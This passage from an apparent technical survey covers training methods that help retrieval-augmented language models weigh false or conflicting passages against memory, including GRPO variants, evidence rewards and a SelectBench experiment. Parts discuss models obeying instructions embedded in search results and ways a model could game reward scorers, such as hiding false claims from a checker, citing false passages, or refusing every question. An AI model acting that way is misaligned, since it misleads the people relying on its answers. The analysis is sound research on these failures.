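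Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then looked at what determined whether the balanced model changed its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the rival one predicted the outcome 96 percent of the time. The model had learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible. This works when the model can recognize a right answer it failed to produce, as people often can with trivia, but it doesn't help with the footbridge, where 1931 and 1937 are equally plausible.

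*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) claims that all existing methods fix the direction of trust before seeing the question, so they do well with correct contexts or incorrect ones but not both. This is true of Context-DPO and misleading-only DPO, but the claim seems too broad, since the two balanced methods let the direction vary by question. Training can also teach the model a direction that nobody intended. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads text and images, on 1,834 pairs that preferred the true answer over one supported by a misleading image. The model followed misleading images less overall, but its existing bias toward text grew stronger when the order of text and image changed, so it had partly learned to distrust images.

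### What DPO does to confidence

With supervised training, a reader that couldn't tell true footbridge passages from false ones learned to give the passage's year a probability equal to the base rate $r$. DPO behaves differently. Suppose the pairs prefer the year over a statement of uncertainty when the passage is true, and the reverse when it is false. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the bracket equals $r$, which means

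$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $r$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A reader that began with even odds would then give the year a probability of 98 percent, even though the passages are wrong two times in five. A short training run may stop well before that point, but it moves the reader in that direction.

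*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that DPO made Qwen3-4B's calibration worse, while supervised training on the same data produced well-calibrated confidence. When a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives a 70 percent probability, for example, are right 70 percent of the time. A developer who uses the reader's probabilities to decide when it should decline to answer would have to reset the probability threshold after DPO, using questions that were not in the training data.

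## Reinforcement learning that teaches when to fall back on memory

Supervised and preference training use responses prepared before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the reader writes new answers throughout training, a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. For factual questions, the score, or reward, can be 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. The developer then needs only the right answers, not explanations or passage labels.

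The methods in this section build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each with the others.

### Learning from a group of answers

Suppose the reader sees the Opera House question with a passage that gives 1959, and writes eight answers. Two give 1973 and earn a reward of 1, while six give 1959 and earn 0. GRPO converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

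$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers, including any reasoning before the final year, and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones. If only one of the eight answers had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

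The quantity that training maximizes, as Yuan and colleagues write it, is

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers and $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, if a token in a correct answer starts with a probability of 0.10, it stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 0.12.

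If all eight answers give 1959, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The reader then learns nothing from the question, even if it would have answered 1973 without the passage.

### Why sampling seldom finds the remembered answer

GRPO can reinforce only answers the reader generates. If a false passage leaves the reader with a 1 percent chance of giving the answer it remembers, a group of 32 answers will include that answer about 28 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the group will include it about 3 percent of the time. The reader therefore learns least from questions where a false passage strongly influences it.

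There is some evidence that language models are harder to steer toward recalling an answer than toward copying one. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) identified a vector inside language models that controls whether they copy an answer from the context or recall one, and found copying easier to induce. It tested 27 kinds of factual relation. The prompt can make recall even rarer. In one experiment from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model that had answered 83.7 percent of questions correctly without passages received three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from the context. It declined to answer in all 147 runs. If a training prompt included that instruction, GRPO would have no remembered answers to reinforce.

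The problem is easier when one of the passages is true, because the model can copy the right answer from it. It is hardest when every passage is false, and Knowledgeable-R1 targets that case.

### How Knowledgeable-R1 supplies the missing answers

Knowledgeable-R1 is the method that *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* introduced. Instead of waiting for the reader to recall an answer with the passages in view, it gets the answer without them and then trains the reader to give that answer with them. For each question it uses three sets of answers:

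1. The reader writes 16 closed-book answers from the question alone.
2. The reader writes 16 passage answers from the question and the passages.
3. The method takes the 16 closed-book answers and computes how probable each of their tokens would be if the passages were in the prompt. These are the fallback answers. The reader writes nothing new at this step.

A fallback answer has the same words and reward as the closed-book original, but training adjusts its probability under the prompt that includes the retrieved passage. If the closed-book answer was 1973 and the passage gives 1959, training can make 1973 more likely when the passage is present, even if the reader would almost never have written it there. This differs from ordinary GRPO, which samples answers from the same prompt under which it adjusts their probabilities, and resembles supervised training on the reader's own closed-book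 answers.

The method computes two advantages for each answer. The local advantage compares it only with answers produced the same way, either closed-book or with the passage. The global advantage compares it with all the answers to the question. In a smaller version of the example, with four answers of each kind, three closed-book answers give the correct year, 1973, and all four passage answers give 1959. Three of the eight answers are right, so each right answer gets a global advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. Ordinary GRPO would use only the four passage answers, and because all four are equally wrong, each would get an advantage of zero and provide no training signal.

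Closed-book answers use only their local advantage, and fallback answers use only the global one. Passage answers use the sum of both, which favors answering from the passages. If half the passage answers and half the fallback answers are correct, a correct passage answer has an advantage of 2 and a correct fallback answer has an advantage of 1. The researchers justify this by noting that retrieved text is often more up to date than memory.

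### The reduced penalty for falling back

Fallback answers lose most of these comparisons because Qwen2.5-7B can answer only about a quarter of ConFiQA's multi-step questions from memory, and half of the training contexts are true. On a footbridge question with a true passage, all the fallback answers might be wrong and all the passage answers right, which would give each fallback answer an advantage of −1. Enough cases like this would make the reader less likely to use its memory on any question, including ones like the Opera House question.

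Knowledgeable-R1 therefore multiplies the negative advantages of fallback answers by a coefficient $\beta$ between 0.01 and 1, and leaves the positive ones alone. At 0.01, the penalty of −1 shrinks to −0.01. The method recalculates the coefficient for each batch:

$$\beta=\text{clip}\left(\frac{S_{\text{passage}}-S_{\text{fallback}+}}{S_{\text{fallback}-}},\ 0.01,\ 1\right)$$

$S_{\text{passage}}$ is the total advantage of the passage answers, and the other two terms are the totals of the fallback answers' positive and negative advantages. Before clipping, $\beta$ is the number that, multiplied by the fallback answers' negative advantages, makes the fallback answers' total advantage equal to that of the passage answers. Suppose the fallback answers have positive advantages totaling 12 and negative ones totaling −20. Because advantages within a pool sum to zero, the passage answers total 8,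 and $\beta$ is (8 − 12)/(−20), or 0.2. If the positive total were 10 or less and the negative total were still −20, $\beta$ would be clipped to its minimum of 0.01.

On multi-step questions, $\beta$ fell from 0.23 to 0.01 by the eighth training step. *Resisting Contextual Interference* interprets this as a sign that training had quickly identified the context as unreliable. The formula implies the opposite, since $\beta$ falls when passage answers do better than fallback answers. The low value more likely reflects how rarely the reader's memory was right.

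### Results by scenario

The researchers compared Knowledgeable-R1 with GRPO on contexts that were true, false, conflicting, irrelevant or partly relevant. The true and false contexts come from ConFiQA, and the conflicting contexts combine the two. ConFiQA's QA set has single-fact questions, while its MR and MC sets have multi-step questions. The false contexts change one link in the chain of facts in MR and several in MC. The irrelevant contexts accompany questions from a Chinese pharmacists' examination, and the partly relevant ones come from three collections of multi-step questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. The "closed-book" columns show the untrained model's results without passages.

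| Context | Qwen2.5-7B, closed-book | Qwen, GRPO | Qwen, Knowledgeable-R1 | Llama3.1-8B, closed-book | Llama, GRPO | Llama, Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, QA | 31.7 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 39.9 | 82.6 | 80.0 |
| True, MR | 27.7 | 77.6 | 75.1 | 29.4 | 78.1 | 73.8 |
| True, MC | 24.7 | 77.4 | 75.5 | 26.2 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| False, QA | 32.3 | 26.0 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 44.6 |
| False, MR | 25.9 | 26.9 | 43.9 | 27.1 | 41.6 | 55.4 |
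| False, MC | 25.8 | 19.7 | 37.3 | 27.6 | 35.7 | 41.1 |
| Conflicting | 29.7 | 75.3 | 76.3 | 32.1 | 76.6 | 73.7 |
| Irrelevant | 64.5 | 66.5 | 67.6 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 49.6 |
| Partly relevant, HotpotQA | 20.9 | 27.9 | 31.5 | 20.7 | 34.8 | 37.1 |
| Partly relevant, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.5 | 34.0 | 37.5 | 21.0 | 41.2 | 45.4 |
| Partly relevant, MuSiQue | 4.4 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 14.7 |

The gains on false multi-step contexts are large, especially for Qwen. On false single-fact contexts, Qwen improved by only 3.4 points, to 29.4 percent. Before training, it scored 32.3 percent when given no passages, so the trained reader does not reliably fall back on memory even for simple questions.

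The false multi-step contexts seem to have helped Qwen after training with Knowledgeable-R1. It answered 36.7 percent of the MR questions correctly without any context and 43.9 percent with a false one. For the GRPO reader, the false context lowered accuracy from 31.5 to 26.9 percent. The false contexts probably helped because each changes only one link, so a reader that corrects this link from memory can take the others from the text. A false single-fact context offers no such help. Part of the gain on MR therefore comes from better use of partly true text.

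Better recall also contributes. Without context, accuracy on the same questions rose from 25.9 percent before training to 31.5 percent with GRPO and 36.7 percent with Knowledgeable-R1, which rewards closed-book answers directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) studies this effect separately and argues that reinforcement learning can bring out knowledge a model has but often fails to produce.

According to the paper's abstract, Knowledgeable-R1 causes no degradation when the context is accurate. This is true compared with the untrained reader, but GRPO with the same data reached 77.6 percent on Qwen's true MR contexts, 2.5 points more than Knowledgeable-R1. Knowledgeable-R1 scored lower than GRPO in four of the table's six comparisons on true contexts, by up to 4.3 points. Judging from the percentages, each set has about 600 questions, so each figure has an uncertainty of nearly 2 points and any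 one of these differences could be chance. The loss is clearer for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy on true MC contexts was 70.6 percent with GRPO and 59.8 percent with Knowledgeable-R1.

Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the weight on passage answers. Doubling it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on true MC contexts from 75.5 to 78.0 percent, slightly above GRPO. Accuracy on false ones fell from 37.3 to 32.7 percent, still well above GRPO's 19.7. The doubled weight seems better than the default for a system that searches mostly accurate text.

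The paper's text reports that Knowledgeable-R1 came first with both models on conflicting contexts, but its results table shows this only for Qwen, by one point. On Llama, GRPO leads by 2.9 points. When the prompt contains a true passage, GRPO can find the right answer by sampling, so training on fallback answers has less to improve.

### Which parts matter

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method removed one at a time. The averages below give equal weight to the four combinations of right or wrong memory with a true or false context.

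| Version | Multi-step questions | Single-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| No training on closed-book answers | 64.4 | 61.3 |
| No closed-book or fallback answers (GRPO) | 55.6 | 60.1 |
| No local advantage for passage answers | 64.7 | 59.9 |
| No global advantage for passage answers | 61.0 | 58.2 |
| No adaptive coefficient | 57.0 | 58.0 |

On multi-step questions, the method loses most of its advantage over GRPO without the adaptive coefficient. In a separate test with $\beta$ fixed at 1, which leaves the penalty in full, accuracy averaged 48.1 percent across true and false MC contexts, compared with 48.6 for GRPO. Including fallback answers in training is thus not enough, because the penalties for the wrong ones cancel the benefit of the right ones. Accuracy was 56.0 percent with $\beta$ fixed at 0.01 and 56.4 with the adaptive version, so adapting the coefficient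 adds almost nothing on these questions over fixing it at 0.01.

The single-fact results are harder to interpret. Three of the reduced versions scored below GRPO, and the best fixed value of $\beta$ gave 52.8 percent, compared with 54.9 percent for the adaptive value. These differences are small and the paper reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear which parts help.

Knowledgeable-R1 takes somewhat longer to train than GRPO. Both methods use 32 scored answers per question, but a pass over the training data on eight H100 processors took 98 minutes with Knowledgeable-R1 and 79 minutes with GRPO.

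Two later studies report better results on the same tests with other methods. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, had a stronger model criticize Qwen2.5-7B's answers over several rounds, then fine-tuned Qwen on the resulting right and wrong answers. The fine-tuned model scored 90.9 percent on true MR contexts and 47.6 percent on false ones. Some of this improvement comes from giving complete answers. Models trained on these conflicts tended to stop early, writing "First" for "First Lady of the United States", which exact matching counts as an error. Without the part of the training that discourages early stopping, the two scores fell to 83.0 and 42.6 percent. Some of the differences between methods in the scenario table may also come from the form of the answers.

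Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts*, addressed the sampling problem more directly. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B as specialists: one on true and partly relevant contexts, one on conflicting and irrelevant ones, and one on false ones. A fourth copy, the reader, then wrote its own answers and learned to match the relevant specialist's predictions at each token. Because the specialist can correct every token of a wrong answer, the reader can learn even when it never samples a right one. The reader scored 89.3 percent on true MR contexts, 51.5 on false ones and 44.6 on false single-fact contexts. The method needs a label for each context during training, but not when the reader is in use.

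Both studies reprint Knowledgeable-R1's published figures, so neither independently replicates them. In Wang and colleagues' tests outside the training data, Knowledgeable-R1 did barely better than GRPO, which suggests that much of its advantage may be specific to ConFiQA.

### Recalling first, then reading

In BrPr (Bernoulli-gated reinforcement learning for prior-guided reasoning), Yuan and colleagues have the reader first generate background on the question from memory, without seeing any documents. The reader then uses both this text and the documents to reason to an answer. The background can be useful even if it doesn't contain the answer. Asked who sang four songs on the *Walk the Line* soundtrack, a trained reader wrote that the film was about Johnny Cash and that Joaquin Phoenix played him. It could then identify that one document had mistakenly credited the songs to the character,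 Johnny Cash, instead of the singer, and it chose Reese Witherspoon from another document. A reader trained with ordinary GRPO answered Johnny Cash.

The table gives fuller results from the pilot study of recalling first, which used untrained Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. For each question, one document was true and the others were false or unhelpful. The figures are exact-match accuracy in percent. Without documents, the model scored 28.7.

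| Prompt | True document only | 2 documents | 5 documents | 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 60.5 | 51.8 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Reason, then answer | 59.5 | 52.4 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| Recall and reason in one response | 57.4 | 50.8 | 42.9 | 38.7 |
| Recall before seeing the documents | 53.0 | 53.9 | 48.0 | 41.9 |

With ten documents, step-by-step reasoning alone accounted for about half of the gain from having the model recall its own knowledge before seeing the documents. Recall helped less when the documents were already in the prompt, perhaps because they influenced what the model wrote as its own knowledge.

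When the reader had only the true document, recalling first lowered accuracy because the reader sometimes answered from a wrong memory instead of the correct passage. *Don't Pick a Winner* reports the same weakness in other methods that start from the model's knowledge. Averaged over the four conditions, recalling first changed 135 answers per 1,000 from wrong to right and 96 from right to wrong.

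The trade-off was better on TriviaQA, where the model answered 59.9 percent of questions without documents. The recall-first method gained 15.8 points with ten documents and lost only 2.3 with the true document alone. This is consistent with the method being more useful when the model's memory is better.

### Making the habit implicit

BrPr uses GRPO to teach the reader to weigh text recalled from memory against the documents. A frozen copy of the original model writes the recalled text, so training can improve how the reader uses that text but not the text itself. The reward measures the word overlap between the reader's answer and the reference, and is 0 if the response has the wrong format.

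On half of the training prompts, chosen at random, the method leaves out the remembered text. The reader must then reach the right answer from the question and documents alone, using the same weights. Yuan and colleagues hope that it will learn to consult its memory without writing it down. If $\lambda$ is the probability of keeping the text, they approximate the training objective as

$$\lambda\log P(y\mid x,z,d)+(1-\lambda)\log P(y\mid x,d)$$

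where $x$ is the question, $d$ the documents, $z$ the remembered text and $y$ the response. They show that this rewards a reader whose answers without $z$ resemble its answers with $z$. After training, a developer can run the reader in one step, with no written recollection, or in two steps. The one-step version is faster.

The training data consists of 1,500 questions from Natural Questions, each with one, two, three and four documents, always including a true one. The table compares BrPr with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, again in percent.

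| Test | Untrained, direct | GRPO | BrPr, one step | BrPr, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, true document only | 60.5 | 69.7 | 69.9 | 69.4 |
| Natural Questions, 10 documents | 31.1 | 63.0 | 66.3 | 66.6 |
| TriviaQA, true document only | 79.2 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 84.7 |
| TriviaQA, 10 documents | 53.5 | 80.9 | 81.9 | 82.5 |
| WebQuestions, true document only | 40.4 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 64.0 |
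| WebQuestions, 10 documents | 20.3 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 62.3 |

Training removed the large loss that the pilot found with a single true document. Ordinary GRPO also worked well when a true document was always available. On Natural Questions with ten documents, it doubled the untrained model's accuracy, and BrPr added another 3 or 4 points. With five documents from an actual Wikipedia search, which might not include a true one, GRPO scored 43.0 percent on Natural Questions, one-step BrPr scored 43.6 and two-step BrPr scored 45.3.

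The evidence that the reader learned to recall implicitly is weaker. Yuan and colleagues trained a version that always received the remembered text, then tested it in one step. It scored only 0.6 to 0.9 points lower than BrPr on sets of Wikipedia passages that included a true one, so leaving the text out at random made little difference. A more direct test used five passages that all lacked the right answer, so the reader could succeed only from memory. The GRPO reader scored 16.2 percent, one-step BrPr 17.3, and two-step BrPr 20.7. Most of the improvement appeared only when the reader wrote out what it remembered, and even then unhelpful passages lowered its score by 5 points from the 25.7 percent it reached without any passages.

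A developer who expects many questions without a true passage should probably pay for the second step.

### When the reader has nothing to recall

Knowledgeable-R1 and BrPr both reward right answers and use the model's memory to check the passages, so they help little when the model doesn't remember the relevant facts. Knowledgeable-R1 raised Qwen's accuracy more than 3 points above GRPO's on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the untrained model answered over 20 percent of questions correctly without passages. On MuSiQue, where it answered 4.4 percent correctly, the gain was 0.3 points. One-step BrPr scored 1.9 points below GRPO on HotpotQA and 2.7 points below it on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the two-step version did about the same as GRPO. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to poor recall, since the model answered only 16 to 18 percent of those questions correctly without documents,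 and partly to the difficulty of reasoning through several steps implicitly.

The footbridge question is the extreme case. If the passage gives the right year, the passage-based answers earn the reward and the reader learns to follow the passage. If the passage is false, the closed-book, passage-based and fallback answers are all likely to be wrong, in which case all the advantages are 0 and the reader learns nothing. Over many such questions, the reader learns to accept unfamiliar passages, even if most of them are false.

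The reward also discourages the reader from admitting uncertainty. If a proportion $r$ of such passages are true, naming the passage's year earns $r$ on average, whereas admitting uncertainty earns nothing. The reader's best strategy is therefore to always name the year, however small $r$ is. A developer could change this by giving partial credit for admitting uncertainty. With a credit of 0.5, naming the year would earn more only if more than half of the passages were true.

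## Rewarding the model for judging evidence before it answers

A reward for the right answer doesn't depend on how the reader reached it. Suppose two responses to the Opera House question both give 1973 and earn a reward of 1. One rejects passages 2 and 4 because passage 1 describes fourteen years of building work before the opening, while the other copies the year from whichever passage comes first.

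The problem also appears in a commercial product, Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 Yuanbao responses that had passed a check of the final answer. In 112 of them, the main claim had no valid citation, only one source, or several cited pages that traced back to a single origin.

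A process reward scores how the model judges evidence before it answers. The score can depend on which passages the model cites, which it rejects, and whether its reasons are sound.

### Which part of a response earned the reward

Credit assignment means working out which parts of a response deserve credit for the result. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a reader compares the passages well and then writes the wrong year, training discourages the comparison along with the year. *$S^3$-R1* (2026) gives the example of a model that makes three perfect searches, fails to combine the results, and receives nothing. Its reward is the average of two scores:

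$$R=\frac{R_{\text{EM}}+R_{\text{recall}}}{2}$$

$R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{recall}}$ is the share of the needed documents that the model found.

Suppose eight responses all answer 1959, but only three cite passage 1. With an outcome reward alone, all the advantages are 0, so the reader learns nothing from the question. If citing passage 1 counts as finding the needed document, those three responses earn 0.5 and get an advantage of 1.29, while the other five get −0.77.

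The evidence score changes which responses GRPO prefers, but GRPO still applies the same advantage of 1.29 to every token in the three responses, including the wrong year. A developer could apply the evidence score only to the tokens that discuss the passages, but none of the methods below does this.

### Three ways to score evidence

RAG-RL is a reader trained to answer multi-step questions and cite the passages it used. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a preprint, which they published in 2026 as *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward is

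$$R=5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}]+5\cdot\frac{\text{relevant passages cited}}{\text{relevant passages}}-2\cdot(\text{other passages cited})$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained models to check claims. The model receives a claim, searches a trusted collection up to three times, and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. It also lists its evidence. If $P$ is the evidence it lists and $G$ is the evidence that human annotators chose, the reward is

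$$R=w\cdot 2\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{label correct}]+\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|}+R_{\text{format}}$$

The weight $w$ is 1 if the model finds all of $G$, 0.5 if it finds more than half, and 0 otherwise. A correct label therefore earns nothing if the model finds half of $G$ or less. This is strict for short proofs, since a model that finds one of two required pieces of evidence earns nothing. For claims that lack enough information, $w$ is always 1.

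Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, had a model write a short extract of useful evidence after each search. For a correctly formatted response, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}F_1+0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{searched}] & \text{if } F_1>0\\ 0.2 & \text{if } F_1=0 \text{ and the extracts contain the right answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$F_1$ measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference. A model that extracts "1973" and then answers "1959" gets partial credit of 0.2.

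These rewards differ in how they treat unnecessary evidence. RAG-RL subtracts 2 points for each irrelevant citation, so citing everything is a poor strategy. In Veri-R1, adding one unnecessary item to two correct ones lowers the evidence score from 1 to 0.67. SIGHT has no such penalty, so a model could copy every search result into its extracts.

### What the evidence scores contributed

In RAG-RL, Huang and colleagues varied the number of distractors (passages without relevant information) during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 questions from each of three datasets. The table shows results on one of these datasets, MuSiQue, with up to 18 distractors per question. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit.

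| Training examples | Answer F1 | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 25.4 |
| All with the most distractors | 40.9 | 53.1 |
| Number of distractors rising steadily | 44.7 | 59.8 |
| Half with the fewest, half with the most | 47.2 | 64.5 |

Training on easy examples helped even though the test was hard. Shuffling the examples gave nearly the same result as presenting them in order of steadily increasing difficulty. Easy examples probably helped because they contain few distractors, so the model cites the right passages often enough for GRPO to reinforce that behavior.

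More than half of the gain came from rewarding formatting alone, with no reward for judgment. Huang and colleagues trained a version with only the formatting reward on the half-easy, half-hard set, and its combined score for answers and citations rose from 25.6 to 41.8. Adding the answer and citation rewards raised the score to 54.5.

Veri-R1 provides clearer support for including evidence in the reward. Without the evidence term, Qwen2.5-3B's evidence score rose for about 40 training steps and then declined. Without the weight $w$, the share of responses that found all the evidence fell sharply after 60 steps, and He and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a shortcut for predicting the labels.

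With the full reward, Qwen2.5-3B gave both the right label and the right evidence more often on all five test sets. On FEVER, a set of short claims, the share it got right on both rose from 19.0 to 49.1 percent, and nearly all of the gain came from supported and refuted claims. On EX-FEVER and SciFact, more than half of the gain came from claims without enough information to judge, for which He and colleagues relaxed the evidence requirement. Finding evidence that disproves a claim remained hard. On SciFact, accuracy on contradicted claims rose only from 2.5 to 14.8 percent, while accuracy on claims without enough information rose from 63.7 to 90.3 percent.

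SIGHT's partial credit made little difference. Removing it lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 37.3 to 36.5 percent. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on multi-step questions and by 1.7 points on single-step questions. But removing the extracts altogether lowered single-step accuracy by only 0.1 points, so on those questions the credit seems mainly to have offset a problem that the extracts caused.

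GRPO can also reinforce wrong answers that earn partial credit as strongly as correct ones, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, but two get a credit of 0.2 for having the right year in their extracts. Those two get an advantage of 1.73, the same as two correct answers among eight would have received.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, found that this can do real damage. They broke each question into single facts, called rubrics, and had a language model judge how many of them a response identified and supported with cited pages. Their reward was

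$$R=0.7\,R_{\text{answer}}+0.3\,R_{\text{answer}}\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

Because $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 0 or 1, a wrong answer receives no reward, however good its evidence. With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter search agent answered 17.5 percent of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a difficult web-search test, compared with 14.7 percent after training on the answer alone. When Zhang and colleagues gave rubric credit to wrong answers too, accuracy fell to 13.3 percent, and it was also below the answer-only result on their three other tests. Restricting the credit to right answers seems safer, but the model then has nothing to learn from when every answer is wrong.

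### Relevant passages that are false

RAG-RL and Veri-R1 reward only relevance. RAG-RL's distractors contain no relevant information, and Veri-R1 searches a collection that the model can trust. Veri-R1 teaches a model to recognize false claims, but only by comparing them with text known to be true. In the Opera House example, one passage claims that the building opened in 1959 and another refutes it, but neither is marked as more reliable.

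Annotators who marked passages by relevance would mark passages 1, 2 and 4, since all three give an opening date for the Opera House, though only passage 1 is right. Under RAG-RL's reward, a response that answers 1973 and cites only passage 1 would earn 5 + 5/3, or about 6.7 points. Citing the two false passages as well would raise the reward to 10, so the reader would learn to present false passages as support.

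This result comes from the labels rather than the formula. If only passage 1 were labeled as good evidence, citing passages 2 and 4 would lower the reward by 4 points. A developer could therefore use RAG-RL's reward to train selective trust by adding false passages and labeling them as wrong to cite. *DACL-RAG* (2025) takes a step in this direction by including counterfactual passages in its curriculum.

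SIGHT's reward differs slightly because the extract must contain the right answer. An extract with only the false year, 1959, earns nothing. But one with both years earns the same 0.2 as one with only 1973, so the model gets no extra reward for leaving out the false year.

### Penalizing false content: the SelectBench experiment

Chen and colleagues' reward for SelectBench, their dataset of contaminated search results, does penalize the use of false text. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a variant of GRPO that *DAPO* (2025) introduced. It changes GRPO in several ways:

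- It lets probabilities rise further in one batch than they can fall. With Chen and colleagues' limits of 0.28 and 0.20, a token in a good answer can go from a probability of 0.10 to 0.128 before it stops contributing, instead of 0.12. This helps the model explore unlikely responses.
- It discards any group of responses that all earn the same reward and samples other prompts to replace it.
- It averages over all the tokens in a group, so a long response has more influence than a short one.
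- It penalizes responses that are too long.

In SelectBench, the model must call a search tool, which returns the same prepared text whatever the query. It then reasons and answers. The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{no search, or the response adopts a forbidden phrase or obeys an embedded instruction}\\ +1 & \text{the answer is correct and complete, with no such fault}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

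A length penalty applies above 768 tokens and reaches −1 at 1,024. Untrained responses averaged 383 tokens, so it seldom mattered.

Chen and colleagues trained two versions of the model. A phrase-matching program scored each response when training DAPO-Rule, while a language model, deepseek-v4-flash, scored each response against a written rubric when training DAPO-DeepSeek. Each run sampled eight responses per prompt and made 130 updates. The phrase-matching program then scored both versions and the original model on the corrected test of 325 items. A response counted as a strict success if the model searched, answered correctly and completely, and neither adopted a forbidden phrase nor obeyed an embedded instruction.

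| Outcome | Original | DAPO-Rule | DAPO-DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict success | 73 (22.46%) | 83 (25.54%) | 86 (26.46%) |
| Correct and complete answer | 276 (84.92%) | 276 (84.92%) | 282 (86.77%) |
| Forbidden phrase adopted | 236 (72.62%) | 225 (69.23%) | 224 (68.92%) |
| Correct answer with a forbidden phrase | 203 | 193 | 196 |
| Embedded instruction obeyed (of 275) | 14 (5.09%) | 18 (6.55%) | 16 (5.82%) |

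DAPO-DeepSeek succeeded on 21 items that the original model failed and failed on 8 where the original succeeded. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 2.4 percent of the time. DAPO-Rule's split was 20 to 10, and one at least that uneven would occur 9.9 percent of the time.

But Chen and colleagues made nine comparisons, covering three outcomes for each pair of models. If nine independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 37 percent. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. DAPO-DeepSeek's p-value rises from 0.024 to 0.217 and DAPO-Rule's from 0.099 to 0.691, and no comparison remains significant. Each version also comes from a single training run, so repeating the training could give different results.

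The experiment can't show which judge is better either, because the two versions' results differ by three items and their batch sizes also differed. DAPO-Rule had trained against the same phrase-matching rules used in the final scoring, so it should have had an advantage there if it had mainly learned to evade them. It did not do better, which is mildly reassuring.

After training, DAPO-DeepSeek's accuracy stayed at 67.7 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and at 60.0 percent on questions with clean passages. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that the model kept its abilities, but it may also mean that 130 small updates were too few to change the model much.

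Training did not make the model less likely to obey embedded instructions, perhaps partly because of how the reward is structured. A response that adopts a forbidden phrase already receives the full −1 penalty, so also obeying an instruction does not lower its reward further. Nearly three-quarters of the original model's responses contained such a phrase. A separate penalty for obeying instructions would distinguish the two faults.

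### Why correct answers failed

The original model answered correctly 85 percent of the time but achieved strict success 22 percent of the time. The difference consists entirely of correct answers that came with a forbidden phrase. The scorer checks correctness only in the visible answer, but Chen and colleagues had it search the reasoning as well for forbidden phrases, so that the reward would detect false text copied there. A model can therefore lose points for naming a false claim in order to reject it.

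DAPO-Rule did not change the number of correct answers. All of its gain came from correct answers in which the scorer no longer found a forbidden phrase. Trained responses were also about 12 tokens shorter. The model may have stopped treating some false claims as true, or stopped discussing them. Finding out which would require reading a sample of the responses or scoring the visible answer and the reasoning separately.

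The reward also favors refusing a question, which scores 0, over answering it correctly with a forbidden phrase, which scores −1. On the test items, the original model would have averaged about −0.5 under the rule-based reward, so it would have scored higher by refusing every question. Training did not teach it to do this, probably because it refused so rarely that there were few refusals to reinforce. Refusals of answerable questions rose from three to four with DAPO-Rule and fell to one with DAPO-DeepSeek. A longer run could still teach the model to refuse every question.

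### How a reader can game an evidence reward

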